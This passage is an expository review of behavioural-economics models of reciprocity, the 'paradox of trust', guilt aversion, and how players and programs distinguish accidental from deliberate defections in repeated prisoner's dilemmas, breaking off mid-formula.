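If A also cares about reciprocity, there can be another equilibrium. Suppose A thinks that B expects A to refuse. B plans to answer a refusal with a refusal, which will give A 0 when B could have given A 3, so A sees B as unkind, with a kindness of −3/2. A's own kindness is 1 for helping and −1 for refusing. With a reciprocity weight of Y_A, helping is worth 2 − 1.5Y_A to A and refusing is worth 1.5Y_A. If Y_A is at least 2/3, A refuses, which confirms what B expected. (If Y_A is above 2/3, there is also a third equilibrium, in which A helps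 with probability 1/2 − 1/(3Y_A).)

So two people who both care strongly about reciprocity can end up with nothing, although B would have returned A's help. Strangely, A gives up 2 units to punish B for a refusal that B would make only if A refused first. This can happen because, under the formula, B's plan is rated by what it gives A if A behaves as B expects.

The ultimatum game has a similar problem, because the same person can accept or reject the same offer in equilibrium. Suppose B has a Y of 0.1 and A offers B 3 units out of 10. The equitable payoff is 5, and rejecting the offer would cost A 7. If B thinks A expects acceptance, the offer falls 2 short of the equitable payoff. The satisfaction of rejecting it is then worth 0.1 × 7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 3 units B would lose, so B accepts. If B thinks A expects rejection, the shortfall is 5, because B believes A expected to leave B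 with nothing. Rejecting is then worth 0.1 × 7 × 5 = 3.5, so B rejects.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger proved that every game of the kind they study has at least one equilibrium, but they gave no rule for choosing among several. One may have to know what two particular players expect of each other, and how much they care about reciprocity, to predict what they will do.

### Combining intentions with outcomes

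In both models so far, B does not care whether A ends up richer or poorer than B. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, B does care, and A's kindness is the product of two numbers. The first is the amount by which B's expected payoff exceeds A's, which is negative if A comes out ahead. The second is an intention factor, which is 1 if A had a relevant alternative, meaning an option that would have given B less if A's move was kind, or more if it was unkind. If A had no such alternative, the factor is a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. Someone with a factor of 0 responds only to intentional kindness, and someone with a factor of 1 cares only about the outcome.

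In the helping game, if A helps and expects a return with probability q, B can expect 3 − q and A can expect 3q − 1. The difference is 4(1 − q). B's reply changes A's payoff by 3, so with a reciprocity weight ρ, B gains 12ρ(1 − q) in reciprocity utility by helping back and loses 1 in material payoff. B never returns help if ρ is at most 1/12. Above that,

q = 1 − 1/(12ρ).

This probability rises with ρ but never reaches 1. If A were sure of a return, A would expect both players to end with 2, and equal payoffs count as neither kind nor unkind. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, the same help would still be kind, because A could have left B with 0.

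The two models also differ when A has to help. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, B sees no kindness in forced help and never returns it. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, a B with ρ = 1/4 returns voluntary help two-thirds of the time, and forced help one-third of the time if B's factor for unintended outcomes is 1/2. Experimental evidence favours Falk and Fischbacher's model, because participants still respond to random and forced moves, though less strongly than to voluntary ones.

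When 2 francs was the most that the other person could give, students rated giving it slightly unkind, although it was kind by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's definition. Falk and Fischbacher's model matches the students in treating it as unkind, because the giver kept 8 francs and gave only 2. However, they designed the model with these ratings in mind, so the ratings are not an independent test. One of their experiments, a three-person prisoner's dilemma, provides separate evidence that reciprocity is more than a dislike of inequality. Almost 47% of cooperators paid to punish defectors, even though the punishment did not reduce the inequality between cooperators and defectors.

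### A test that measured beliefs

Most experiments on reciprocity record only what people do, not the beliefs in these models. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, measured both. They had 132 students at the University of Antwerp play a sequential prisoner's dilemma once, in pairs. The payoffs in euros were twice those of the helping game plus 2, so helping cost €2 and gave the other player €6. Because the payoffs were doubled, their thresholds of 1/9 and 1/6 are half the helping game's 2/9 and 1/3.

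Before playing, first movers estimated how often second movers would return help and how often they would answer a refusal with a refusal. They also estimated second movers' average belief about first movers' choices. Second movers answered matching questions, including two about the first movers' estimates. Each answer within 5 percentage points of the truth earned €3.

Dhaene and Bouckaert used these answers to test Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model without knowing anyone's Y. For each player, they calculated which move would earn the most money and which would give the highest reciprocity payoff. If a player chose a move that did neither, no value of Y could explain the choice.

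| What the first mover's beliefs favoured | Helped | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helping, for money and reciprocity | 4 | 2 |
| Helping for money, refusing for reciprocity | 6 | 1 |
| Refusing for money, helping for reciprocity | 5 | 1 |
| Refusing, for money and reciprocity | 12 | 35 |

The model fitted the choices of 52 of the 66 first movers (79%). Of the other 14, 12 helped even though their beliefs gave them neither a financial nor a reciprocal reason to do so. Dhaene and Bouckaert suggest that hope or a wish to avoid guilt may have motivated them.

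The 79% figure is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because either choice fitted the model when money and reciprocity favoured different moves. First movers who chose by tossing a coin would have fitted it about 60% of the time. Money alone could explain 46 of the 52 choices that fitted, so only 6 require reciprocity to explain. When the two motives conflicted, 11 of 13 first movers helped, regardless of which motive favoured helping. This looks more like a general inclination to help than reciprocity as the model defines it.

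All the second movers behaved consistently with the model. Of the 27 who had received help, 10 returned it, and none of the 39 who had been refused help gave any. But either response to help fits the model, because a selfish player would keep the money and a reciprocal player would return the help. Only helping after a refusal would have contradicted the model, and selfish or inequality-averse players would also have refused to help in that case. The results are still evidence against unconditional altruism, since an altruist could give the other player €6 at a cost of €2 whether or not that player had helped.

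If everyone has the same Y, a return rate of 37% corresponds to a Y of about 0.25 in the units of the helping game. The same rate could equally come from a population in which 37% of people have a higher Y and the rest have a lower one.

Dhaene and Bouckaert also ran a simplified ultimatum game with 172 students in Leuven, in which the first mover proposed either splitting €10 equally or keeping €7 and giving the other player €3. Again, 78% of first movers and all second movers fitted the model. All the first movers who did not fit it proposed an equal split, perhaps because they cared about a fair outcome for its own sake.

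### How well people's answers capture their beliefs

On average, the students' beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma were quite accurate. First movers expected 28% of second movers to return help, and second movers thought first movers expected 30%, compared with an actual rate of 37%. In the ultimatum game, first movers expected second movers to reject 34% of unequal offers, but the actual rate was only 9%. The model's equilibrium requires correct beliefs, so the model fits the ultimatum game less well, even though most individual choices were consistent with the players' beliefs.

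The belief questions also have weaknesses. Because the bonus allowed an error of 5 points either way, someone certain the true figure was 100% had no reason to answer more than 95%. Some students seem to have misread the question about replies to a refusal and given the opposite percentage. First movers' average answer to it was 84%, although every second mover refused.

Errors of this size can change whether a choice fits the model. Suppose a first mover expects 36% of second movers to return help and is certain that all of them will answer a refusal with a refusal. The expected payoff is €2.16 from helping and €2 from refusing, so helping is in the first mover's financial interest. But if the first mover reports that 95% will answer a refusal with a refusal, instead of 100%, the calculated payoff from refusing rises to €2.30. Neither money nor reciprocity then appears to explain the choice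 to help, so it counts as evidence against the model.

Asking about beliefs may also change how people play. Dhaene and Bouckaert cite experiments by Rachel Croson in which such questions reduced cooperation, and another study that found no effect. Asking afterwards would avoid this, but players might then report beliefs that justify what they did. Second-order beliefs are even harder to measure. The students estimated the average answer in the other room, but the model requires each second mover's belief about what one particular first mover expected.

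## Whether trusting someone is a kind act

Suppose that in the trust game A sends B the unit, which is tripled to 3, because A is certain that B will return 2. B does so, and both end up 1 unit better off. Isoni and Sugden show that this cannot be an equilibrium in Rabin's model, even though most people would call it reciprocity. They call this result the Paradox of Trust.

### The paradox step by step

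In the situation that Isoni and Sugden want to explain, A always sends, B always returns, and each knows what the other will do and expects. They add that B would return less often if B simply had to choose between the same two divisions and A had made no move. Otherwise B might just like equal payoffs, and A's trust would have nothing to do with B's choice. Their argument has four steps:

1. A is certain that B will return 2 units. A is therefore choosing between 0 for each player and 1 for each player.
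2. A's kindness depends on what else A could have given B, leaving out any option that is worse for both players. Holding is worse for both, so sending is the only option left.
3. Sending gives B exactly as much as the only remaining option does, so it is neither kind nor unkind.
4. B gives up money only to repay kindness or punish unkindness. B has neither to respond to, so B keeps all 3 units.

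This contradicts the starting assumption that A was certain of a return. Rabin noticed a version of the problem in 1993. He thought people probably would cooperate in such a game, and suggested that theorists might have to add a separate desire to reward trust to their models.

Other models have the same problem. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, sending is not kind, because A expects both players to end up with the same amount. In David Levine's 1998 model, B prefers to be generous to generous people, but B learns nothing about A's generosity from a move that B was already sure A would make.

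The result can hold even when A is not certain that B will return. If A thinks B will return with probability p, A expects to gain p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 by sending. When p is above 1/2, this gain is positive and holding is worse for both players, so Rabin's measure excludes holding from the comparison. Sending therefore counts as kind under this measure only when A expects to lose money by it.

### Which alternatives count

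Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's 2004 model avoids the paradox by changing the second step. They leave out an option only if another is at least as good for both players whatever B does, and better for someone in at least one case. Holding stays in because A could end up with −1 by sending. The least A could give B is therefore 0 and the midpoint is 1/2, so sending has a kindness of 1/2 even when A is certain of a return.

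B still needs a strong concern for reciprocity. In the trust game, B is certain to return only if the weight Y is at least 2, compared with 1/3 in the helping game. The threshold is higher because B loses 2 units by returning and A gains only 2, whereas with helping B loses 1 and A gains 3, and because A's trust is half as kind as A's help when A is sure of being repaid.

Isoni and Sugden object that this definition gives strange answers in other games. These games differ only in what happens if A sends and B keeps, and in each one they assume A is certain that B will return. The table shows how kind sending is under each definition, including one that Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger proposed in reply.

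| Payoffs to A and B if B keeps | Rabin | Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004 | Their revised definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 3 (the trust game) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third games, A gains by sending, no matter what B does, and B gains by returning. Sending looks merely sensible in both. Under the 2004 definition, however, sending is kind in the second game but not in the third, although the only difference is that keeping is less bad for B in the third. B has no reason to keep in either game, so it is hard to see why this difference should make A less deserving.

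Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accept that this is a flaw. Their revised definition leaves out any option that A could replace with another that is at least as good for A whatever B does, and sometimes better. This excludes holding in both altered games but not in the trust game. They say they have not come across another game in which the revision matters. *Essays on Conditional Cooperation* (Shi, 2025) reaches the same results in all three games by a different rule. Shi assumes that B will choose whatever pays B most, and leaves out A's options that are worse for both players. A selfish B would keep the money in the trust game, so holding is not wasteful there.

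This suggests that trust could be called kind because A has taken a risk that only B's goodwill can remove. Isoni and Sugden anticipate this argument. They reply that if A would have sent the unit even to someone who was going to keep it, A was being kind but was not relying on B, and so was not trusting B in the usual sense. If A sent it only because B was going to return 2, A was trusting B but not giving anything up. According to Shi, Isoni and Sugden also reject the revised definition.

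Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also argue against Rabin's definition, and one of their arguments concerns the sudden change at p = 1/2. With Rabin's set of alternatives and their own formula, A's kindness falls gradually to 1 as p rises to 1/2, then drops immediately to 0. As a result, no expectation about a B whose Y is above 1 can be correct. Such a B always returns if A expects a return less than half the time, because sending is then kind, and never returns otherwise, because sending is then not kind.

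They also question whether to judge holding by what A believes in equilibrium. If A held, A would not be acting on the belief that B would return, and holding is not wasteful without that belief.

Their own measure is also odd in that, as in the helping game, A's move seems kinder the less A expected back. Sending is three times as kind when A is sure that B will keep everything as when A is sure of a return. Battigalli (2025), in *Reciprocity*, finds the same pattern in a similar game.

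### Whether self-interest cancels kindness

Both sides appeal to intuition about motives. Isoni and Sugden imagine an employer who pays more than necessary because they expect grateful workers to work harder. A worker may see this as a way to increase profit rather than a kindness, and feel free to be just as selfish. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger reply that a firm can be kind even if it expects to gain from high wages, just as friends can be kind even if they expect to benefit from the friendship.

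Strassmair (2009), in *Can intentions spoil the kindness of a gift?*, tested this with 100 participants in Innsbruck. Player A had 20 points and could send player B 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 of them, which the experimenter tripled. B started with nothing. A lottery then decided whether B could send anything back. The chance that B could was 80% in one treatment and 50% in the other, and everyone knew it from the start.

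Whatever B planned to return, A could expect less when B had a 50% chance of being allowed to return anything. If expecting a reward makes a gift less kind, B should find the same gift kinder in that treatment and return more when allowed to. B stated a reply to each possible amount before learning the actual one, and later rated the kindness of each amount on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Points A sent | B returned (80% chance) | B returned (50% chance) | Kindness (80% chance) | Kindness (50% chance) |
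|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.93 | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| 10 | 6.75 | 4.93 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| 15 | 11.06 | 10.13 | 5.56 | 5.60 |
| 20 | 17.31 | 16.47 | 6.38 | 6.47 |

B's returns did not differ significantly between the treatments for any amount, and three of the four averages were slightly higher when the chance of repayment was higher. The kindness ratings differed in the direction the theory predicts, but only the difference for 10 points was significant at the 5% level. Second movers also reported more appreciation for small gifts, and less anger and contempt, when the chance of repayment was lower. Strassmair concludes that expecting a reward may affect how B feels about a gift but does not spoil its kindness or reduce what B gives back.

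The experiment was small because only second movers whom the lottery allowed to reply made a decision that counted, 16 in one treatment and 15 in the other. Their replies to a gift of 20 points varied so much that the experiment could have missed returns being about 8 points higher in the 50% treatment, a difference of half the average return.

More importantly, trusting lost A points on average in both treatments. An A who sent 20 points and correctly predicted the average reply would have expected about 14 back in one treatment and 8 in the other. The treatments therefore compared a smaller expected loss with a larger one, whereas the paradox arises when A expects to gain.

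Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich (2025), in *Positive reciprocity when motives are ambiguous*, came closer to that case in an online experiment with 6,983 American adults. A could take a sum of money and leave B with nothing, or let B divide 70 cents. B could then give A 50 cents and keep 20, or do the reverse. In one version, the sum A could take was 35 cents, so A would gain by trusting B if B was generous. In another, it was 70 cents, so A would lose by letting B divide the money, whatever B did. In a third, A had no decision to make and B divided the money.

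| What A gave up | Share of second movers who gave A 50 cents |
|---|---|
| 70 cents, so A was bound to lose | 59.2% |
| 35 cents, so A could gain | 50.7% |
| Nothing, because A had no decision | 19.8% |

A possible selfish motive for trusting reduced B's generosity by 8.5 percentage points, but generosity was still 31 points higher than when A had done nothing. Both differences are statistically significant. The 31-point difference contradicts Rabin's model, in which A deserves no more for trusting B than for doing nothing if A expects to profit. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model and Falk and Fischbacher's do not predict the 8.5-point difference, since B receives the same from A with or without the possible selfish motive.

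Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich propose a model in which a helpful move scores 1 if it leaves the helper worse off and 1 − θ if the helper also gains. The discount θ lies between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. It allows B to treat A's motive as partly caring and partly selfish.

B may also have been rewarding A for being a generous person, since someone who gives up 70 cents is probably more generous than someone who gives up 35. Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich argue that Levine's model cannot explain their results, because it rules out anyone who values another person's money more than their own, and B had to give up 30 cents to give A 30. But a similar theory without that restriction could fit the same data.

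Other experiments, including Orhun's (2018) in *Perceived motives and reciprocity*, also find that people reciprocate the same helpful action less when the first mover is more likely to have had a strategic reason for it. Shi describes one comparison between two versions of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, only one of which let B punish a refusal. When B could punish, A might have cooperated only to avoid punishment, and 35% of second movers returned A's cooperation, compared with 57% when B could not.

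Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model predicts the opposite. Punishing A would leave B with less, so the threat of punishment makes refusal look worse for B and cooperation look kinder by comparison. The abstract *Reciprocating to Strategic Kindness* reports a very similar finding and links the decline in reciprocity to second movers' belief that the helper was less altruistic.

*You always meet twice* describes a trust game that the same two people played twice. Players reciprocated trust more often when the second round came as a surprise than when they had known about it from the start. Partners seem to reward good behaviour that could not have been strategic. But in the online experiment, trust that could benefit the person who trusted still earned far more generosity than no move at all, so self-interest probably makes trust seem less kind, but still kind.

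### Doing one's part

Isoni and Sugden's own answer to the paradox is that B may not be repaying kindness. They regard kindness as a free gift, so an act isn't kind if the giver expects to profit from it. They see trust as the first step in a joint activity meant to benefit both people, and B returns the money to complete it. They call this reciprocal cooperation, which means doing one's part in a mutually beneficial practice if others do theirs.

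The formal version builds on Sugden's 1984 model of voluntary contributions to a shared good. Each person asks what contribution would be best for them if everyone in the group had to give the same amount. They are obliged to give that amount or the least that anyone else in the group gives, whichever is smaller. They otherwise pursue their own interests.

To apply this to trust, suppose A can put 2 units into a common fund or end the game. If A contributes, B can contribute 2 units or nothing. Each unit in the fund pays 0.75 to both players. If only A contributes, A ends with 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and B with 1.5. If both contribute, each ends with 3 − 2 = 1. Both would choose a rule that everyone contributes over a rule that nobody does. So once A has contributed, B is obliged to contribute too, although B would earn 0.5 more by refusing. A can foresee this and contributes, and B's obligation is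 just as strong even though A expects to profit.

The model explains why B might respond differently to A's trust than to a simple choice between two divisions. But it assumes the sense of obligation it uses to explain B's behaviour, and Isoni and Sugden only sketch how it would work in a trust game.

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich's results also show that reciprocal cooperation can't be the whole explanation. An A who gave up 70 cents could get back at most 50, so the two had no mutually beneficial arrangement for B to uphold. Yet second movers were most generous to these people. Reciprocal cooperation can explain why 51% repaid an A who could gain, but kindness better explains why 59% repaid an A who could not.

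### Living up to expectations

B may also return the money to avoid letting A down. Economists call this guilt aversion when B loses utility by giving A less than B thinks A expected. A closely related idea is trust responsiveness, where people fulfil trust because they believe someone has placed it in them. Isoni and Sugden point out that wanting to confirm another person's expectations is different from wanting to repay their kindness.

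In the trust game, an A who expects a return with probability p expects a payoff of 2p − 1. If B keeps the money, A gets −1, which falls short by 2p. With a guilt weight G, B therefore gets 3 − 2pG by keeping and 1 by returning, and returns if

pG ≥ 1.

The more strongly A expected a return, the more willing B is to give one, which is the reverse of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model. The paradox therefore doesn't arise, since B has the strongest reason to return when A was certain of it. But if G is above 1, B returns if A was certain of a return and keeps if A was certain of none, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. A's move can help B work out which expectation A held. A selfish A sends only if p is at least 1/2, so B can infer from A's sending that p is at least that high, and will return if G is above 2.

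Early experiments asked second movers what they thought first movers expected. Those who thought that first movers expected more also gave more, which supported guilt aversion. *Public goods games and psychological utility* (Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi, 2016) describes how Tore Ellingsen and colleagues challenged this evidence in 2010. People who intend to be generous may assume that others expect generosity, so their intention may cause the belief rather than result from it.

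Ellingsen and colleagues therefore asked first movers what they expected and showed the answers to second movers before the second movers decided. First movers did not know their answers would be shown, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The correlation between expectations and generosity disappeared, including in a trust game.

The average may have hidden opposite reactions. Kiryl Khalmetski and colleagues used the same method in 2015 with people dividing money. Among those who responded significantly to the recipient's expectations, about 70% gave more when the recipient expected more. The other 30% gave less, apparently because they enjoyed exceeding expectations, and the two groups' responses cancelled out.

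Dhami and colleagues then applied the method to a game in which two players contributed to a shared good at the same time. Overall, contributions rose with the partner's expectations, and 95% of the players who responded significantly were mainly guilt-averse. But a partner who expects a large contribution may also be planning to make one, so some players may have been matching the contribution they anticipated. This problem does not arise in a trust game, where B already knows what A has done.

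Strassmair's trust game data allow a small test of both ideas. When B thinks A expected more, B should return less if expected rewards spoil a gift, but more if B is guilt-averse. The estimated effect of B's belief was positive but not significantly different from zero, and the beliefs came from unpaid answers that B gave after deciding.

B may even care less about A's expectations than about appearances. Malmendier et al. (2014), in *Rethinking Reciprocity*, argue that the leading models overlook external motives like this. Someone who has received a favour may feel more social pressure to give, or worry more about their image, without feeling any more altruistic towards whoever did it.

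### What B has to infer

These accounts can all lead B to return the money, but they require B to find out different things about A. They also differ on how B should react to learning that A was confident of getting money back.

| Account | What B needs to infer about A | Effect of A's confidence on B's willingness to return |
|---|---|---|
| Rabin | Whether A expected to lose by sending | Removes it once A expects to gain |
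| Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | How likely A thought a return was | Lowers it gradually |
| Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich | Whether A stood to gain, and how far that explains the move | Lowers it if A expected to gain |
| Reciprocal cooperation | Whether A was doing its part in a practice that benefits both | None |
| Guilt aversion and trust responsiveness | How much A was counting on B | Raises it |

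Ellingsen and colleagues found that A's stated expectations made no difference on average, which fits reciprocal cooperation best. But a mixed population could produce the same result if A's confidence made some second movers suspect that A's favour was calculated and made others reluctant to disappoint A.

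## Telling a mistake from a deliberate defection

Suppose execution errors reverse one intended move in ten, and A has just failed to help B. Before the move, B put the probability that A would mean to help at p. B can now use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that A meant to help.

A failure to help can come about in two ways. A meant to help and slipped, which has probability εp, or A meant not to help and carried this out, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). The probability of a slip is the first as a share of the total:

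P(A meant to help, given that A did not) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

This is above one half when εp > (1 − ε)(1 − p), which simplifies to

p > 1 − ε.

A slip is the more likely explanation only if 1 − p, the probability that A refuses deliberately, is lower than the error rate. At an error rate of 0.1, this requires B to have been more than 90% confident of A's good intentions beforehand.

| B's earlier confidence that A would mean to help, p | Probability that the failure was a slip (ε = 0.1) |
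|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |

If one move in ten goes wrong by accident, more than two-thirds of the failures by a partner who means to help 80% of the time are deliberate. A failure is less likely to be a slip when accidents are rarer. For a partner who means to help 95% of the time, the chance that a failure is a slip falls from 68% to 16% when the accident rate drops from one move in ten to one in a hundred.

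B can gain by forgiving a failure even if it was probably deliberate. Suppose A will return B's next help if the failure was a slip, but will never help again if it was deliberate. Ignoring further errors, B gives up 1 by helping and gets back 3 if the failure was a slip, so B gains on average by forgiving when the probability of a slip is above 1/3. At an error rate of 0.1, this requires p to be above about 0.82, whereas p must be above 0.9 for a slip to be the more likely explanation.

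Further moves can reveal A's intention. If that intention stays the same from round to round, each failure divides the odds that A means well by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 here, and each act of help multiplies them by 9. With p = 0.95, the odds start at 19 to 1. One failure reduces them to about 2 to 1, and a second in a row leaves a 19% chance that A means well. B would therefore excuse the first failure but not the second.

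### Forgiving at a fixed rate

Generous tit-for-tat handles the same problem without estimating anything about A. The idea goes back to *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985), which proposed some unconditional generosity as a remedy for the damage that errors do to tit-for-tat. In the helping game with an error rate of 0.1, the earlier formula gives a forgiveness rate of 1 − 1/(0.8 × 3), or about 58%.

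This rate depends on the payoffs and the error rate, so B applies the same rate to every partner. B punishes 42% of A's failures and forgives the other 58%, both when A's p is 0.95 and most failures are slips, and when A's p is 0.8 and most are deliberate.

But A cannot gain by defecting under the fixed rate, as it can under Bayes' rule. If B forgives every failure that is probably a slip, A can refuse on purpose in almost one round in ten and still be forgiven. Each refusal that goes as planned raises A's payoff by 1 and lowers B's by 3. The most accurate explanation of a single move may therefore be a poor guide to how B should respond to such moves in general.

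A player with a longer memory can go easier on an isolated failure without calculating whether it was deliberate. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies strategies that count how often the partner defected in the last n rounds. Without errors, such a strategy can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if each remembered defection lowers the maximum probability of helping by c/(nb). In the helping game, a player who remembers five rounds can help up to 93% of the time after one failure, but only up to two-thirds of the time after five. A player who remembers only one round must keep to the two-thirds limit after every failure. Almost all of these strategies remain close to equilibrium when errors are very rare.

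### When people can see what their partner intended

If B could see A's intended move, B would not need to infer A's intention. In a laboratory experiment at Harvard, Rand and colleagues let players see each other's intended moves. Pairs of players chose at the same time whether to cooperate, and one intended move in eight went wrong. After every round, the game continued with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5 and 4.

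The main groups saw their partner's intended and executed moves. One set of control groups saw only executed moves, and another played without errors. The experiment had 338 participants, including the controls. Three of the four control groups came from an earlier experiment, so differences between the participants may have affected the comparison. The table shows how often players cooperated in their last four games, after they had had time to learn.

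| | Benefit/cost 1.5 | Benefit/cost 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, intended moves visible | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |
| Errors, intended moves hidden | 32% | 59% |

Theory predicts that making intentions visible has a large effect at the lower ratio. When intentions are hidden, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect, but when they are visible, cooperation is also an equilibrium. The estimated earnings fit this prediction. When intentions were hidden, always defecting earned 3.7 points per game, more than any other strategy that Rand and colleagues considered. When intentions were visible, always defecting earned 4.1 points, while tit-for-tat based on the partner's intended moves earned 5.5.

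Rand and colleagues estimated the mixture of 17 strategies that best explained people's choices. Strategies that ignored executed moves made up 77% of the mixture at the lower ratio and 69% at the higher one. These figures include people who always defected (18% and 10%) or always cooperated (2% and 7%), so only slightly more than half of the players in each game responded to intentions alone. When a partner's intended and executed moves differed, 82% of players' next moves matched the intended one, which is consistent with these estimates.

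Some players considered both what their partner intended and what their partner did. At the lower ratio, about 15% were "punitive", meaning they counted a round as cooperative only if the partner had meant to cooperate and had done so. They therefore held accidental defections against the partner. At the higher ratio, about 19% were "tolerant" and retaliated only if the partner had meant to defect and had done so. They forgave a partner who tried to defect but cooperated by mistake.

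Tolerance makes sense when cooperation is valuable, because a partner who has cooperated by accident may be willing to continue. Rand and colleagues suggest that players may have been punitive because they disliked earning less than their partner, or because they feared that a partner who had defected by accident would expect retaliation and defect first. The data cannot separate these explanations. The evidence for tolerance is weaker. Players cooperated 36% of the time after an attempted defection that failed and 28% after one that succeeded, but this difference is not statistically significant.

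Players who could not see intentions seem to have tried to infer them. Of the strategies that cooperated at all, 43% looked back at most one round when intentions were hidden, compared with 74% and 81% when they were visible. At the higher ratio, 81% of the cooperative strategies overlooked a partner's first defection when intentions were hidden, compared with 59% when they were visible. This patience did not make up for the missing information, since cooperation was still 16 percentage points lower when intentions were hidden.

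The way chance is described also affects how intentional a bad result seems. In a follow-up with 96 online participants, Rand and colleagues described the same random process either as an error that changed a player's move or as a lottery attached to the move. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated a bad result after a cooperative choice as less intentional when the process was described as an error (2.27) than when it was described as a lottery (3.33).

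### A program that waits for more evidence

Computer scientists had already tried to automate this kind of inference. In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau (2006) describe a program called the Derived Belief Strategy, which they entered in a 2005 tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each game lasted 200 rounds, and one move in ten went wrong.

The program predicts the partner's next move with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. It starts by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat and then revises the rules as follows:

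1. If the partner responds to an outcome in the same way several times in a row, the program treats that response as a fixed rule.
2. If the partner then breaks the rule, the program records a violation but continues to plan its own moves as if the rule still held.
3. If the partner follows the rule the next time it applies, the program attributes the violation to an error and resets the count.
4. If the violations continue past a limit, the program concludes that the partner has changed its behaviour and learns new rules. The limit was four in the most successful version.

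A limit of one or two would be too strict, because errors often come in clusters. Au and Nau calculate that a game of this length has an 84% chance of errors in two consecutive rounds and a 16% chance of errors in three.

Players in the tournament did not learn when their own moves had gone wrong either. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, a longer account of the program, point out that after such an error the two players remember the round differently. If A means to cooperate but defects by accident, A believes it cooperated, so B's retaliation looks unprovoked to A. The Derived Belief Strategy treats a brief retaliation like any other possible error and keeps cooperating, which gives the partner a chance to stop. An apology might end the retaliation sooner, if the partner had reason to believe it.

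The best version came third out of 165 programs. The two ahead of it each had a team of other programs that sacrificed their own scores to raise their leader's score. The table compares the best version with tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The percentages are shares of rounds played against opponents outside such teams.

| | Both cooperated | Cooperated while the opponent defected | Average score | Rank |
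|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived Belief Strategy | 54% | 15% | 408.0 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 388.4 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 388.2 | 33 |

Tit-for-two-tats achieved mutual cooperation as often as the Derived Belief Strategy, but it also cooperated more often with opponents that were defecting. The Derived Belief Strategy did better because it was more selective about which defections it forgave.

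The Derived Belief Strategy also did well against other sets of opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran more than a thousand tournaments with error rates of up to 10%, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. It had the best record and finished first in at least half of the tournaments it entered. Despite being forgiving, it was also strong in games without errors. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ranked it twelfth of 176, behind eleven strategies that learning algorithms had trained to score highly. But it was not among the fifteen best in Glynatsi, Knight and Harper's tournaments with both errors and random match endings, perhaps because short matches leave little time to learn a partner's rules.

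The program works best against partners with consistent habits, which most of the entrants had. Au and Nau acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could exploit it by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting without provocation. If these defections are rare enough, the program can't distinguish them from errors. A Bayesian player who forgives every probable slip has the same weakness.

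### Treating intentions as hidden states

The Derived Belief Strategy determines whether a partner's habits have changed, but it does not calculate the probability that a particular move was intentional. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) describes an agent that does. The paper compares two learning agents in a repeated simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

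The simpler agent treats the moves executed in the last round as the state of the game. If its partner defected, it cannot represent the possibility that the partner meant to cooperate. The other agent treats the two players' intentions as the state. It cannot observe these intentions directly, but it sees the executed moves and knows how often errors occur, so it can use Bayes' rule to estimate the intentions after every round.

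The Bayesian calculation needs a value for p, which the agent learns from experience. For each combination of intentions, it counts how often it believes the partner went on to cooperate or defect. It begins with equal counts for every possibility, so it starts with no opinion about the partner. The agent uses these counts to interpret each defection, then updates them based on that interpretation.

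Both agents choose moves by active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience that values a move for both its expected payoff and the information it may reveal. Early in a game, cooperating is a good way to find out whether the partner will reciprocate. Even an agent that can recognise a slip needs this exploration to learn that cooperation is worthwhile. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value of information, neither agent achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds once errors occurred.

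### How many defections to forgive

Mahadew and Shock also ask how many defections such an agent can attribute to error when it considers h rounds together, where h is the number of rounds it plans ahead. They compare two explanations of k defections in h rounds. The partner meant either to cooperate every time, which has a prior probability of pʰ, or to defect every time, to which they assign the remaining 1 − pʰ.

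Under the first explanation, the k defections were errors and the other h − k moves went as planned. Under the second, it is the other way round. The odds in favour of the first explanation are therefore

pʰ/(1 − pʰ) × [(1 − ε)/ε]^(h − 2k).

The agent should forgive as long as these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the largest number of defections to forgive, k*, which is the following value rounded down:

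½ × [h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)].

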